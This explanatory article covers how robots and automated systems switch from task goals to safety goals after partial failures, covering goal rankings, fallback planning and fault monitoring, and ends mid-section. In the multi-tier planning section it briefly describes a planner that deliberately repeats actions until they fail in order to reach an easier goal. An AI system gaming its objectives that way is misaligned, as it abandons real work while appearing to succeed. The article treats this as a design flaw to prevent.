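# Switching from a task goal to a safety goal when part of a system fails

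## What it means to change goals when part of a system fails

To carry out the tasks people give them, robots and software agents depend on sensors, motors, data links and models of their surroundings. Any one of these can fail while the others keep working. The agent may then have to set its task aside, for a while or for good, and pursue safety instead, for example by slowing down, stopping, moving out of the way or calling a person. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics, control engineering and automated driving have studied this change of goal, often under different names.

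In this invented example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Two laser scanners at opposite corners of its body measure the distance to nearby objects, and their fields of view partly overlap. In a corridor, the front scanner starts to give bad readings. It reports four metres of free floor when a linen trolley is two metres away. The motors, radio and rear scanner still work. The robot can carry on as before, slow down, or stop by the wall and call the ward.

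The robot's task goal is to deliver the medicine, which is what the pharmacy sent it to do. A safety goal is an outcome that limits harm whether or not the medicine arrives, such as the robot standing still by the wall, out of the way, with a nurse informed. The loss of one scanner while everything else works is a partial failure. A goal switch happens when the safety goal takes precedence over the task goal in controlling what the robot does.

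This definition depends on which goal takes precedence. Safety was already among the robot's goals before the scanner went wrong, but it avoided people while still heading for the ward. Slowing down doesn't always count as a switch. A robot that creeps along the corridor or waits for somebody to move the trolley is still delivering medicine. The robot has switched once it would stay by the wall even if the way to the ward were open. Switching leaves a patient waiting, and a robot that gives up at every odd reading is of little use to a hospital.

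### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error.

Suppose a passing bed has knocked the front scanner's mount loose. The loose mount is the fault. The beam now points slightly upwards, passes over the trolley and measures the distance to a cupboard behind it, so the robot's map shows free floor where the trolley stands. That wrong entry in the map is the error. If the robot then runs into the trolley, it has failed. If it turns into a side corridor first, the error never affects its behaviour and, like many errors, causes no failure.

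Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A scanner is meant to measure distances, so a wrong distance is a failure of the scanner, and that failure is a fault in the robot that contains it. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure partial when some functions fail but the system still offers part of its services in a degraded mode. A specification may name such modes, for instance slow, limited or emergency service. The hospital robot can still drive, brake and send messages, but it cannot reliably sense what is in front of it.

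### What designers prepare

Several terms describe what a designer can arrange for in advance. Automotive publications often use these terms without defining them, and sometimes in different senses, so an example of each is useful.

A fail-safe system may stop providing its service when part of it fails, but stopping does little harm. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they cause is about as large as the benefit of correct service. For example, a robot arm may have a spring-loaded brake that electric power holds open. If the power is cut, the spring closes the brake.

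A fail-operational design keeps the service going after a failure, but usually only briefly. Schorn (2021), in a thesis on road vehicles, writes that after a single failure, certain systems in an automated car must keep working until the car has either handed control to a human driver or driven itself into a safe state, even if it has not finished its trip.

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced but defined performance after a partial failure. Fu, Terechko and colleagues (2022), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, designed an automated car that can resort to additional low-cost driving channels, in effect simpler backup systems, in exchange for some comfort or availability. They proved that a formal model of the design meets five safety requirements, but the proof does not show that a car on the road matches the model.

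A fallback is the prepared behaviour that an agent adopts when normal operation is no longer justified. A safe state is a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The two are easy to confuse because for many machines both amount to standing still. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physically acting AI systems, notes that stopping immediately may suit a stationary arm but can be dangerous for a balancing robot, a platform carrying a person, or a robot holding something hot. If an arm is holding a hot pan, the fallback is to put the pan down, and the safe state is the pan on the bench with the arm at rest. In automated driving, the stopped condition that a vehicle should reach is called the minimal risk condition.

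### Why a complete failure is often the easier case

If the hospital robot had lost all power, its brakes would have closed and it would be standing in the corridor, perhaps in an awkward place. But nobody would have to work out what it should do next, and anyone walking past could see that something was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this a halt failure. The front scanner has instead had what they call a content failure. It still sends distances on time and in the right format, but the distances are wrong.

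Unlike a robot that has failed completely, a robot with a partial failure can still act, so it must choose whether to continue its task or switch to a safety goal. This is difficult because the failure may have corrupted the information it uses to choose. For example, if a tilted scanner misses a trolley and shows the corridor as clear, the robot will carry on, which would be correct if the scan were accurate. A better route planner would not prevent the collision, because it would rely on the same faulty scan.

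An alarm would help, but it can go off when nothing is wrong or fail to go off when service is lost. A failure can also affect users of the same service differently. Suppose the collision-avoidance software receives the scanner's data on time, but the route planner receives it, say, half a second late. The service has then failed for the route planner, but a check on the data reaching the collision-avoidance software will find nothing wrong.

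*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that gradual faults are especially difficult because a drifting sensor can keep producing plausible values while accuracy and safety margins shrink. Adding a second sensor helps less if it shares a clock, power supply or calibration procedure with the first, since one fault can then affect both. The survey also says that partial failure is more common than total failure in robots that split perception, planning and control between on-board and remote computers. This claim is inferred from how such robots are built, not from a count of incidents, but it is reasonable because a robot with many separate dependencies has many ways to lose one of them.

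Designers can sometimes turn a partial failure into a complete one, which is often easier to handle. Avižienis and colleagues describe fail-controlled systems, which fail only in specified ways, such as going silent instead of sending wrong data. If a tilt sensor shut off the robot's front scanner as soon as the scanner's mount came loose, the robot would lose part of its view, but the loss would be known. This method doesn't help when silence is itself dangerous, as when a two-legged robot loses all power on a staircase and falls.

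### The interrupt and the wrench

Psychologists studied how to choose between goals under time pressure before roboticists did. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, asked how a mind that does roughly one thing at a time can serve many needs. The computer programs that simulated human thinking at the time mostly pursued a single top-level goal through layers of subgoals. Such a program can end a subgoal when it has reached it, come near enough, used up its allotted time or tried all its methods without success. It can also keep further goals in a queue, but this is too slow in an emergency because the new goal has to wait until the program finishes the current one.

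Herbert Simon proposed an interrupt system with two requirements. First, some processing must run continuously, or almost continuously, alongside the current activity to detect conditions that call for an interruption. A single processor can do this by switching rapidly between the two. Second, the monitoring program must be able to set the current program aside when an urgent, high-priority need arises. Afterwards the person may abandon the old activity or resume it.

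Simon noted that an alarming stimulus, if it persists, may keep interrupting the response it triggered, so that no organised response gets under way. A robot whose alarm flickers on and off could likewise keep restarting its move to the wall and never reach it. He also described how practice makes interruptions rarer. An unskilled cyclist breaks off a conversation to attend to the road, whereas a skilled one follows a single program that combines talking with keeping balance. Designers can similarly make some safety requirements standing conditions on the task, so that it needs to be interrupted less often.

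Simon says his paper is about people, and its idea was not wholly new. He built on work by the psychologists Donald Hebb and Donald Lindsley, and he pointed to EPAM, a program simulating rote learning, which already interrupted its learning to attend to each new syllable. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) count a proposal by John Dewey among theories in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals, and they name Simon as one of several later theorists who developed the idea. Still, Simon's two requirements are an early and unusually clear statement of what a goal switch needs. The urgent needs he lists come from alarming events in the surroundings, the body's dwindling reserves and associations in memory. He does not include damage to the noticing process itself, which is the kind of damage a robot with a bad scanner has.

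Twenty years later, *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described a robot that interrupts its task in roughly this way. The robot runs the Procedural Reasoning System, a control program from the research institute SRI International that represents the robot's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly so that it can revise them as it runs. In the paper's scenario, the robot assists an astronaut on a space station, who has asked it for a wrench. On the way, the robot notices a malfunction light for one of the station's jets. It ranks the jet above the wrench, so it postpones the errand, diagnoses the fault and corrects it. Then it resumes the errand and reports to the astronaut.

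Many earlier planning programs could find a new way to a goal when the old way failed, but Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) wrote in a companion paper, *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, that they knew of none that could change the priorities among its goals. A robot running such a program would have looked for another route to the wrench while the jet kept failing.

In the actual experiment, SRI's robot, Flakey, drove along real hallways while a person at a keyboard simulated the jet failure. On that signal, the system interrupted whatever it was doing, including route planning, and diagnosed the failure by following actual space shuttle procedures. According to the companion paper, the system at that stage interrupted its work immediately by default, and the designers had not yet added rules for deciding whether and when an interruption was desirable. Moving the program from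 a simulator to the physical robot also made it less able to respond to changing goals. The work therefore showed that a robot could put off a task for something more urgent, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot could judge when to do so.

The broken jet, moreover, belongs to the station, and nothing in the scenario is wrong with the robot. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) comes closer to a fault in the system itself, applying the same program to malfunctions in the jets that control the space shuttle's attitude. Georgeff and Ingrand remark that emergencies in this setting quite often arise during less critical work. In another account of this application, they include sensor faults among the malfunctions, along with leaking components, multiple alarms, and failed regulators and jets. If sensors can fail, an alarming reading may mean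 a bad jet or a bad sensor. The hospital robot faces the same doubt when its two scanners disagree about the trolley.

### The jobs in a goal switch

For the hospital robot, the whole change from delivering medicine to standing safely by the wall, and back, consists of these jobs:

1. Rank: settle beforehand when safety outranks the delivery.
2. Notice: detect that the front scanner's readings no longer fit the other evidence.
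3. Diagnose: find out which scanner is wrong and what the robot can still do without it.
4. Decide: choose between carrying on, slowing down and giving up the delivery.
5. Switch: suspend the delivery, so that it no longer controls the wheels.
6. Reach safety: get to the wall with the equipment that still works.
7. Call: tell the ward where the robot and the medicine are.
8. Resume: take up the delivery again only when there is good reason to rely on the scanner.

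## Ranking the goals before anything fails

A robot that has just lost a scanner has little time and poor information for making a decision, so its designers need to settle in advance which goal takes priority. "Safety first" is too vague a rule because the hospital robot puts people at some risk every time it moves, so the designers also have to specify how much risk a delivery justifies.

Designers can write the ranking as a weighted sum, a strict order, a strict order with a threshold, or a hard limit. All the hospital numbers in this section are invented.

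### Weighted sums

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1,000 for hitting a person. It is carrying twenty deliveries to the ward in one trip. With both scanners working, the chance of a collision on the trip is 1 in 50,000, an expected loss of 0.02 points, so the robot sets off. Then the front scanner's mount comes loose and the chance rises to 15%. The expected loss is now 150 points, but the deliveries are worth 200, so the robot drives on.

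It would have stopped if it had only one delivery on board, because 10 is less than 150, but the number of deliveries doesn't change the danger to the people in the corridor.

Raising the penalty for a collision only partly helps. At 100,000 points, the robot makes its ordinary trips and stops when the scanner fails. But a milder fault that raises the risk to 1 in 1,000 would carry an expected penalty of 100 points, so the robot would stop if it had one delivery on board but keep driving if it had twenty. At 1,000,000 points, even an ordinary trip carries an expected penalty of 20 points, so a robot with a single delivery never leaves the dock.

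Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that goals are often measured in units with no natural exchange rate, such as money, time and carbon emissions, and that a weighted sum can reach only some of the reasonable compromises. Suppose the robot with the bad scanner could take a quieter corridor and make eight of its deliveries at a risk of 8%. The quiet corridor beats stopping only if a collision costs less than 1,000 points, and beats the main corridor only if it costs more than about 1,700. No cost meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the quiet corridor. A manager who wanted as many deliveries as possible at a risk below 10% would choose it.

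Weights work better when the planner can limit the task's total value. In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) describe a planning system for an underwater vehicle that surveys several areas and then travels to a recovery point. They set the reward for recovery far above the combined reward for all survey positions, so that no amount of optional surveying could outweigh getting the vehicle back. They also had to make each survey reward larger than the penalty for the energy used to earn it, or the planner would have skipped the survey. This approach is harder to apply to collisions, because a planner multiplies the penalty for a collision by its probability, and a small enough probability makes any fixed penalty negligible.

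### Strict orders, thresholds and hard limits

A strict order is also called lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If safety comes first, the hospital robot picks the action with the lowest risk of collision and considers deliveries only to break ties. In this example, standing at the dock has no risk and a trip has a 1 in 50,000 risk, so the robot never leaves it.

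*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) shows how a program can learn to follow such an order by trial and error. The program receives a separate reward for each goal. In each situation, one version of the method discards every action whose expected safety reward falls short of the best by more than a small tolerance. It then picks the remaining action with the highest expected task reward.

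They prove that this method settles on the strict order if, among other conditions, the program keeps trying every action in every situation and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know that difference beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss of safety reward can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the program discounts each further step into the future. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 can lead to a loss of 10. The guarantee also covers only the program's final behaviour, so a robot could still hit people while learning.

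A threshold on the safety goal lets the robot leave the dock. In the version that Tercan and Prabhu study, the designer sets a threshold for every goal except the last, and improvement beyond it doesn't count. The robot compares options on safety by the smaller of the safety score, s, and the threshold, t. If s is the probability of a trip without a collision and t is 0.9999, any risk below 1 in 10,000 is safe enough. Staying in the dock scores 1 and an ordinary trip scores 0.99998, but both count as 0.9999. Because they tie on safety, the robot chooses by deliveries and sets off. With the faulty scanner, the trip scores 0.85, so the robot stands still however many deliveries are on board.

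A hard limit that forbids any plan with a risk above 1 in 10,000 gives the same answers here. The two methods differ when no plan meets the limit. Suppose the scanner fails at a blind corner, where stopping carries a 1 in 200 risk of a collision and backing up to the wall with the rear scanner carries a 1 in 500 risk. The hard limit forbids both, which leaves the robot with no permitted action. With the strict order and a threshold, the robot backs up to the wall because that is less risky.

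| Situation | Weighted sum (collision costs 1,000) | Strict order | Strict order with threshold | Hard limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both scanners work | Delivers | Stays at the dock | Delivers | Delivers |
| Front scanner faulty, standing still is safe | Drives on with twenty deliveries, stops with one | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Front scanner faulty at a blind corner | Drives on with twenty deliveries, backs up to the wall with one | Backs up to the wall | Backs up to the wall | No permitted action |

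This matters for partial failures because a fault can make it impossible to meet a limit that was easy to meet before. Skalse and colleagues say one advantage of a strict order is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable. Hard limits can also be ranked. Tercan and Prabhu note that a planner can add them one at a time, starting with the most important, until no plan satisfies them all.

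Someone still has to justify setting the threshold at 1 in 10,000 and specify whether it applies per trip or per day. If it applies per trip, a robot that makes fifty trips a day at just under the threshold would have a collision about every 200 days. The robot also treats all risks below the threshold as equal, so it might choose a route with a 1 in 11,000 risk of collision over one with a 1 in 50,000 risk to save a few seconds.

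Some designers instead set the limit relative to the best available option. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with needing to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time. A relative safety limit is risky after a failure because, if the robot may run at up to twice the lowest attainable risk, a fault that raises the lowest attainable risk also raises the permitted risk.

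Thresholds are also difficult to combine with learning. The usual methods evaluate the next action using only the current situation, but if a limit covers a whole shift, the right action also depends on how much risk the robot has already run. Tercan and Prabhu found that a widely used learning method with thresholds performs poorly on a common kind of task, where the main goal is to reach a destination and the lesser goals concern the route. They propose an alternative that adjusts the robot's behaviour directly, and show that it works on benchmark problems, though not yet on a robot in a corridor.

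### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. The designers rank a set of rules, each of which measures how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement. For instance, a rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. Braking reduces that energy, so the rule favors braking even when the car can't avoid a collision.

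Designers may leave some rules in a rulebook unranked relative to each other. If they rank every rule in a single line, the rulebook becomes a strict order. A car that follows a strict order need not stay parked to satisfy its safety rules, because a rule can score zero, meaning no violation, once the outcome is good enough. In one experiment, the clearance rule measures how far the car comes inside a chosen distance from an obstacle, so any greater distance scores zero.

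A rulebook ranks outcomes without forbidding any, so the car always has a least bad option. In one test, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it would have more room to brake before hitting the other vehicle. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The designers who chose that second ranking had decided in advance to accept a faster impact if it kept the car from being at fault.

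Censi and colleagues argue that such choices shouldn't be left to engineers, and that the main safety and liability priorities should be set in regulation after public debate. Their production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Likewise, the hospital should decide how much risk a delivery justifies, and the robot's supplier can then implement that decision in software.

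### A less ambitious goal for each model of the world

The rankings so far compare outcomes, but after a failure the robot may predict those outcomes wrongly. When a plan fails, many planning programs replan using the same model of the world that has just proved wrong. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) instead has the designer write several models, ordered by how much they assume, and pair each with its own goal.

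Their example is a robot in a corridor that can walk one cell at a time or run across several:

- In the most optimistic model, walking and running always work, and the goal is to reach the far end without a scratch.
- In the middle model, moving may scratch the robot, and the goal is to reach the far end, scratched or not.
- In the most cautious model, the robot may fail to advance when it walks, and running may break it. The goal is to be back at base for servicing.

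The robot starts with the optimistic model. After each action, it checks whether its current model can explain the result. If not, it moves down to the most optimistic model that can and takes on that model's goal. It moves to the middle model after a scratch, and to the most cautious one after a step that leaves it in the same place.

A valid solution must contain a workable plan for every point at which the robot might have to move down. In the optimistic model, running is the fastest way to the far end and does no harm, but in the cautious model it can break the robot, which then can't reach any of the three goals. So the robot walks from the first step, before anything has gone wrong.

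Ciolek and colleagues also had to prevent the planner from exploiting failures. If a planner assumes that every possible result of an action will eventually occur, it may repeat an action until the action fails, because failure leads to an easier goal. They therefore treat failures as results that may happen but the planner can't rely on. The hospital robot could have the same problem if standing by the wall were the easiest way to finish a shift.

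For the hospital robot, the optimistic model might assume that both scanners are accurate, with the goal of delivering within ten minutes. The middle model might assume that only the rear scanner is accurate, with the goal of delivering slowly along an empty service corridor. The cautious model might rely on neither scanner, with the goal of standing still with the ward informed.

The method has been shown only on a very small scale. The corridor has three cells and the robot has two actions, yet the planner took about 600 seconds to find a solution. The robot can do this planning before it sets off, but a hospital has far more than three locations. The framework also has no way to return to a more optimistic model once a fault has cleared.

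Moreover, the robot moves down to a less optimistic model only when it observes something its current model doesn't predict. Ciolek and colleagues found that the problem has no solution if the robot is already scratched when it starts. The robot cannot reach the optimistic goal, but a further scratch changes nothing it can observe, so it never moves down to the middle model. A hospital robot that left the dock with a misaligned scanner might similarly be stuck with the wrong goal.

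### Weakening a requirement and restoring it

A system that switches between a few prepared goals can give up more than it needs to. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, describe a method that loosens a requirement only as far as necessary and tightens it again when conditions improve. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows and inspects a pipeline.

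They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Its two main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each with a time interval in seconds. The vehicle's visibility requirement is:

□[0,1] (visibility < 20 ⇒ ◇[0,5] distance to pipeline < 10)

Whenever visibility falls below 20 metres during the next second, the vehicle must get within 10 metres of the pipeline within 5 seconds. The designer also sets the weakest acceptable version of this requirement, which allows 15 seconds. A second requirement is that thrust exceed 100 newtons, and its weakest acceptable version lowers the threshold to 50.

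The logic also gives a margin by which the vehicle meets or misses a requirement. Suppose thrust is 110 newtons now and 80 a second later. The vehicle misses the requirement of 100 newtons by 20, but it would meet a weaker requirement of 70 by 10. Chu and colleagues measure the weakening as the difference between these margins, which is 30 newtons here.

When a thruster fails or the water turns cloudy, the software uses a model of the vehicle's movement to search for the smallest weakening of the requirements that lets the vehicle meet them, and for the actions that would do so. When the thruster recovers or the water clears, it searches for the largest strengthening. Ideally, the software would weaken a requirement whenever no sequence of actions could guarantee it. Checking this continually would take too much computing, so the software waits for particular events, such as a reported thruster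 failure, and depends on something else to detect the failure.

Chu and colleagues compared their method with TOMASys, a framework that responds to each problem with actions fixed at design time. They generated 100 random scenarios, varying the timing of failures, visibility, the number of usable thrusters and the positions of the vehicle and pipeline. The vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 metres of pipeline with their method and 49.63 metres with TOMASys. Results varied considerably between scenarios, with standard deviations of 36.68 metres for their method and 23.30 metres for TOMASys.

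They also added up the margins by which the vehicle met its weakest acceptable requirements during each disruption. Their method led by 26.9 on visibility, roughly double the total for TOMASys, and by 24.3 on thrust. The method optimises something close to these margins, so the length of pipeline inspected is better evidence of its performance. But that result doesn't show that weakening the requirements caused the improvement, because the new method also planned its actions afresh for each situation, and the experiment didn't test such planning with fixed requirements.

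The search added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, out of the 0.5 seconds available. It failed to find a solution in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles, so a designer would still need a simple fallback.

Chu and colleagues say their method doesn't suit non-negotiable safety requirements, such as collision avoidance. This suggests relaxing only the hospital robot's task requirements. Its delivery limit might go from ten minutes to fifteen and then thirty, while the required distance from people stays the same. If the robot can't deliver within thirty minutes, it has no acceptable version of the task left and should switch to the safety goal.

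### Protecting the means of calling for help

As a last resort, the hospital robot stands by the wall and informs a nurse, which requires battery charge, a working radio and knowledge of its location. It can use up or lose any of these even while the delivery is going well. Ciolek and colleagues' robot does not run because running could leave it unable to achieve even its least ambitious goal. By the same reasoning, the hospital robot should protect its means of calling for help from the moment it leaves the dock.

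Suppose the robot has 35 units of charge and the delivery takes 30. Getting to a wall and keeping the radio on for an hour takes another 10. The robot has enough charge to deliver, but if the scanner fails near the ward, the radio may go dead before anyone comes, so the robot should recharge first. The reserve must also allow for damage that makes the robot move slowly and take longer to reach the wall. The robot should also avoid a shortcut through a basement without radio coverage, or a long, featureless corridor where it may lose track of its position and be unable to tell a nurse where it is.

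The underwater vehicle in GRAVITAS comes close to this rule. Its planner may start a movement only if the vehicle has enough energy for it. Bride and colleagues used model checking, an exhaustive search through the possible behaviours of a model, to show that their example model never produces a plan in which the battery runs out during the mission. A vehicle that meets this energy requirement can still reach a survey position without enough charge to get back. The large reward for recovery is meant to prevent this, but the designers also let certain critical survey positions override the rewards. If the vehicle doesn't have enough energy to visit those positions and get back, it visits them and may not return.

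In another example, calling for help conflicts with a second safety goal, staying hidden. When no friendly ship is near, the vehicle must surface to report by satellite, but a hostile ship may be close enough to see it. The model checker showed that the vehicle couldn't both report and stay hidden. After the designers added an option to move away first, it found a plan that did both. Designers can look for conflicts like this before a mission, while there is still time to add another option.

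A hard limit suits these reserves, since a healthy robot can usually satisfy it by recharging or taking another route. But the limit should apply only to the task. Once the robot has switched to its safety goal, it must be able to use the reserve. Otherwise the limit would stop it from using its last 10 units to reach the wall and call the ward.

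## Noticing that operation is no longer normal

A ranking of goals has no effect until the robot notices that something has gone wrong. To notice, it has to compare what it observes with what it expected. A difference between the two is called a discrepancy, and the component that compares them while the robot runs is called a monitor.

With its front scanner tilted, the hospital robot sees the free floor it expects, so it finds no discrepancy. It can notice the fault only by checking an expectation that doesn't depend on the front scanner alone. As before, all the hospital numbers in this section are invented.

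### Expectations that come from the plan

*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) classifies the expectations of goal-reasoning agents, which can form and change their own goals. The simplest kind covers one action at a time. Before each action, the agent checks that the last action had its intended effects and that the preconditions of the next one hold. If the hospital robot calls a lift and the door stays shut, the robot finds out at once. But this check misses anything that was true earlier and has since changed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that checks only its latest action doesn't notice that an opponent has turned off a beacon it turned on earlier.

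An agent can instead predict the whole state of its surroundings after each action and compare the prediction with what it observes. That reveals the dark beacon, but it also raises an alarm about unexpected mud far from the agent's route. A narrower check covers only the accumulated effects of the agent's own actions. Another method, goal regression, works backwards from the goal to find the smallest set of conditions that the rest of the plan needs. For the hospital robot, these might include medicine on board and an unlocked ward door, but not a spilled drink on another floor. Goal regression requires the least sensing, but the agent must know its goal and have a complete plan for reaching it.

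For quantities such as fuel, some agents predict a range. If the hospital robot sets off with 30 to 32 units of charge and the first corridor uses 5, it predicts that 25 to 27 will be left. A reading of 22 is a discrepancy, perhaps caused by a dragging brake.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that the checks covering more than the latest action guarantee that the agent has reached its goals when it finishes. But the guarantee depends on accurate observations. If the sensor in the medicine compartment is stuck on "full", the check passes even when the compartment is empty. A delivery plan also contains little information about whether a scanner is accurate, so checking only the plan would probably miss the hospital robot's fault.

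### Physical models and second sensors

A physical model can predict what a sensor should read. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called a residual. The hospital robot has a map and can work out its position with the rear scanner, so it can calculate the distance to the next wall that the front scanner should measure.

A tilted beam travels slightly farther to reach a wall. If the front scanner tilts by 7 degrees, a wall 4 metres away appears only 3 centimetres farther away than it is. But at 2 metres, the same tilt raises the beam by about 25 centimetres, which may be enough to clear a low trolley. A small residual can therefore be the only warning of a dangerous fault. The residual would nearly vanish if the robot predicted each reading by subtracting the distance driven from the scanner's previous reading, because both readings would contain almost the same error.

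Residuals can reveal faults nobody listed in advance, if those faults change the measured quantity. They also raise false alarms when the model is wrong, for instance after the hospital moves a wall.

A system can check redundant sensors against each other without a map. If the front scanner measures 4 metres to a spot and the rear scanner measures 2, at least one of them is wrong, though finding out which takes further work. This check covers only the area both scanners can see, and it misses errors they share, such as when both laser beams pass through a glass door.

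### Setting the threshold

Even a healthy scanner's residuals vary, so the robot needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the residuals of a healthy scanner average zero with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the loose mount shifts the average to 3 centimetres. If the robot raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds 6 centimetres, it will miss most of the faulty readings. Lowering the threshold to 4 centimetres will catch more of them but cause many more false alarms.

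A cumulative-sum test adds up small errors that all point the same way. Let r be the latest residual and S the running sum, which starts at zero. After each reading, the robot calculates:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + r − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the designer wants to detect, so here it is 1.5 centimetres. On a healthy robot, the allowance keeps returning the sum to zero. After a shift of 3 centimetres, the sum grows by 1.5 per reading on average. In the example below, h is 8 and the mount comes loose after the third reading.

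| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual (cm) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Running sum S (cm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

The alarm goes off at the eighth reading, although no single residual has exceeded 6 centimetres. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect readings that are too short.

The next table compares the two tests for a scanner that takes ten readings a second. The errors are assumed to be normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next. The figures for the cumulative sum come from a standard approximation.

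| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 3 cm shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One residual above 4 cm | 4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| One residual above 6 cm | 74 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| One residual above 10 cm | 4 days | 7 minutes |
| Cumulative sum above 8 cm | 3 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Cumulative sum above 16 cm | 23 hours | 1.1 seconds |

Both tests trade missed or late detections against false alarms, but the tradeoff is much better with the cumulative sum when the fault is small and lasting. Doubling its threshold makes false alarms several hundred times rarer and delays detection by only half a second. In practice, errors in successive readings are often related, for instance because the robot keeps measuring the same shiny wall, and this makes false alarms more frequent than in the table.

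The test can miss slow drift. A steady error of 1 centimetre is smaller than the allowance, so the sum keeps returning to zero. The designer can reduce the allowance, but this causes more false alarms unless the threshold is also raised. Recalibration can also hide drift. If the robot resets its baseline every hour to match recent readings, and the mount slips by an amount that adds 1 centimetre of error a day, each hour's residuals shift by less than half a millimetre, and the faulty scanner's readings are treated as normal. Comparing the readings with something that doesn't drift, such as a target at a measured distance from the charging dock, avoids this.

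### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rarer than its mistakes. Suppose a fault occurs on 1 trip in 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm on 95% of the trips with a fault and on 2% of the trips without one. In 100,000 trips, 100 have a fault, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 trips produce 1,998 false alarms. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are real. Whether a 4.5% chance of a fault justifies stopping depends on the consequences of stopping and of carrying on.

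A second monitor can reduce false alarms if the robot waits for both monitors to go off before it responds. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both go off on about 90 of the trips with a fault and about 40 of the trips without one, so a double alarm has about a 69% chance of being real. However, the robot then misses 10 faults instead of 5.

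Much of this gain disappears when the monitors share causes of error. Suppose one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms comes from bright sunlight, which always sets off the second monitor too. Both then go off on about 236 healthy trips, and the chance that a double alarm is real drops to 28%. If everything that causes a false alarm in the first monitor also causes one in the second, the chance falls back to about 4%. A designer who wants to check the front scanner against a second sensor should therefore look for one that works on a different physical principle, such as a bumper switch or sonar, before buying another laser.

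### Anomalies that are not problems

Even a correct alarm may not call for a response. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, give the example of unexpected loud music, which is a problem for a roommate studying for an exam but not for one doing laundry. They call any mismatch between the expected and observed states an anomaly. They count it as a problem only if no plan can reach one of the agent's goals without first removing the anomaly, and the agent can trace the anomaly to a cause it didn't intend.

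In a simulated test of this idea, an underwater vehicle clears mines before six ships cross a harbour. The vehicle expects mines in two areas of the shipping lane. A mine anywhere else is an anomaly, but only a mine inside the lane endangers the ships. One program ignored all unexpected mines, a second cleared every mine it found, and a third cleared only those that endangered the ships. When the vehicle had a short head start and there were many mines, the third program got two more ships across than the second. With a long enough head start, all three programs finished their work, and extra time made no difference.

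In a second simulation, the programs ran an institution with a limited budget for settling disputes with its employees. The program that settled every dispute ran out of money after 140 policies, and the institution's reputation then began to fall. The selective program, which settled only disputes that could lead to a strike, made its money last longer.

In both simulations, the experimenters supplied the knowledge needed to tell problems from harmless anomalies. For the mines, they wrote explanation patterns by hand, and the program recognised a problem when the situation matched a pattern. The results therefore support ignoring irrelevant anomalies when time or money is short, but provide little evidence of how well a program would judge an unfamiliar anomaly.

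The definition also needs care when the anomaly is a fault in the agent. A tilted scanner doesn't make delivery impossible, since the hospital robot might reach the ward without meeting anyone. The tilt is not a problem if delivery is the only goal, but it becomes one if the robot's goals also include keeping the risk of a collision below a threshold. A harmless anomaly can also be evidence of a fault. A trolley that suddenly appears half a metre to the side may not block the route, but a working scanner would have detected it much earlier.

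### Learned components that give no error message

A neural network trained to label objects will usually return a label for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *RoboMonitor* about robots with learned policies, which are programs that turn observations into actions. The actions alone don't show whether the task is going as intended.

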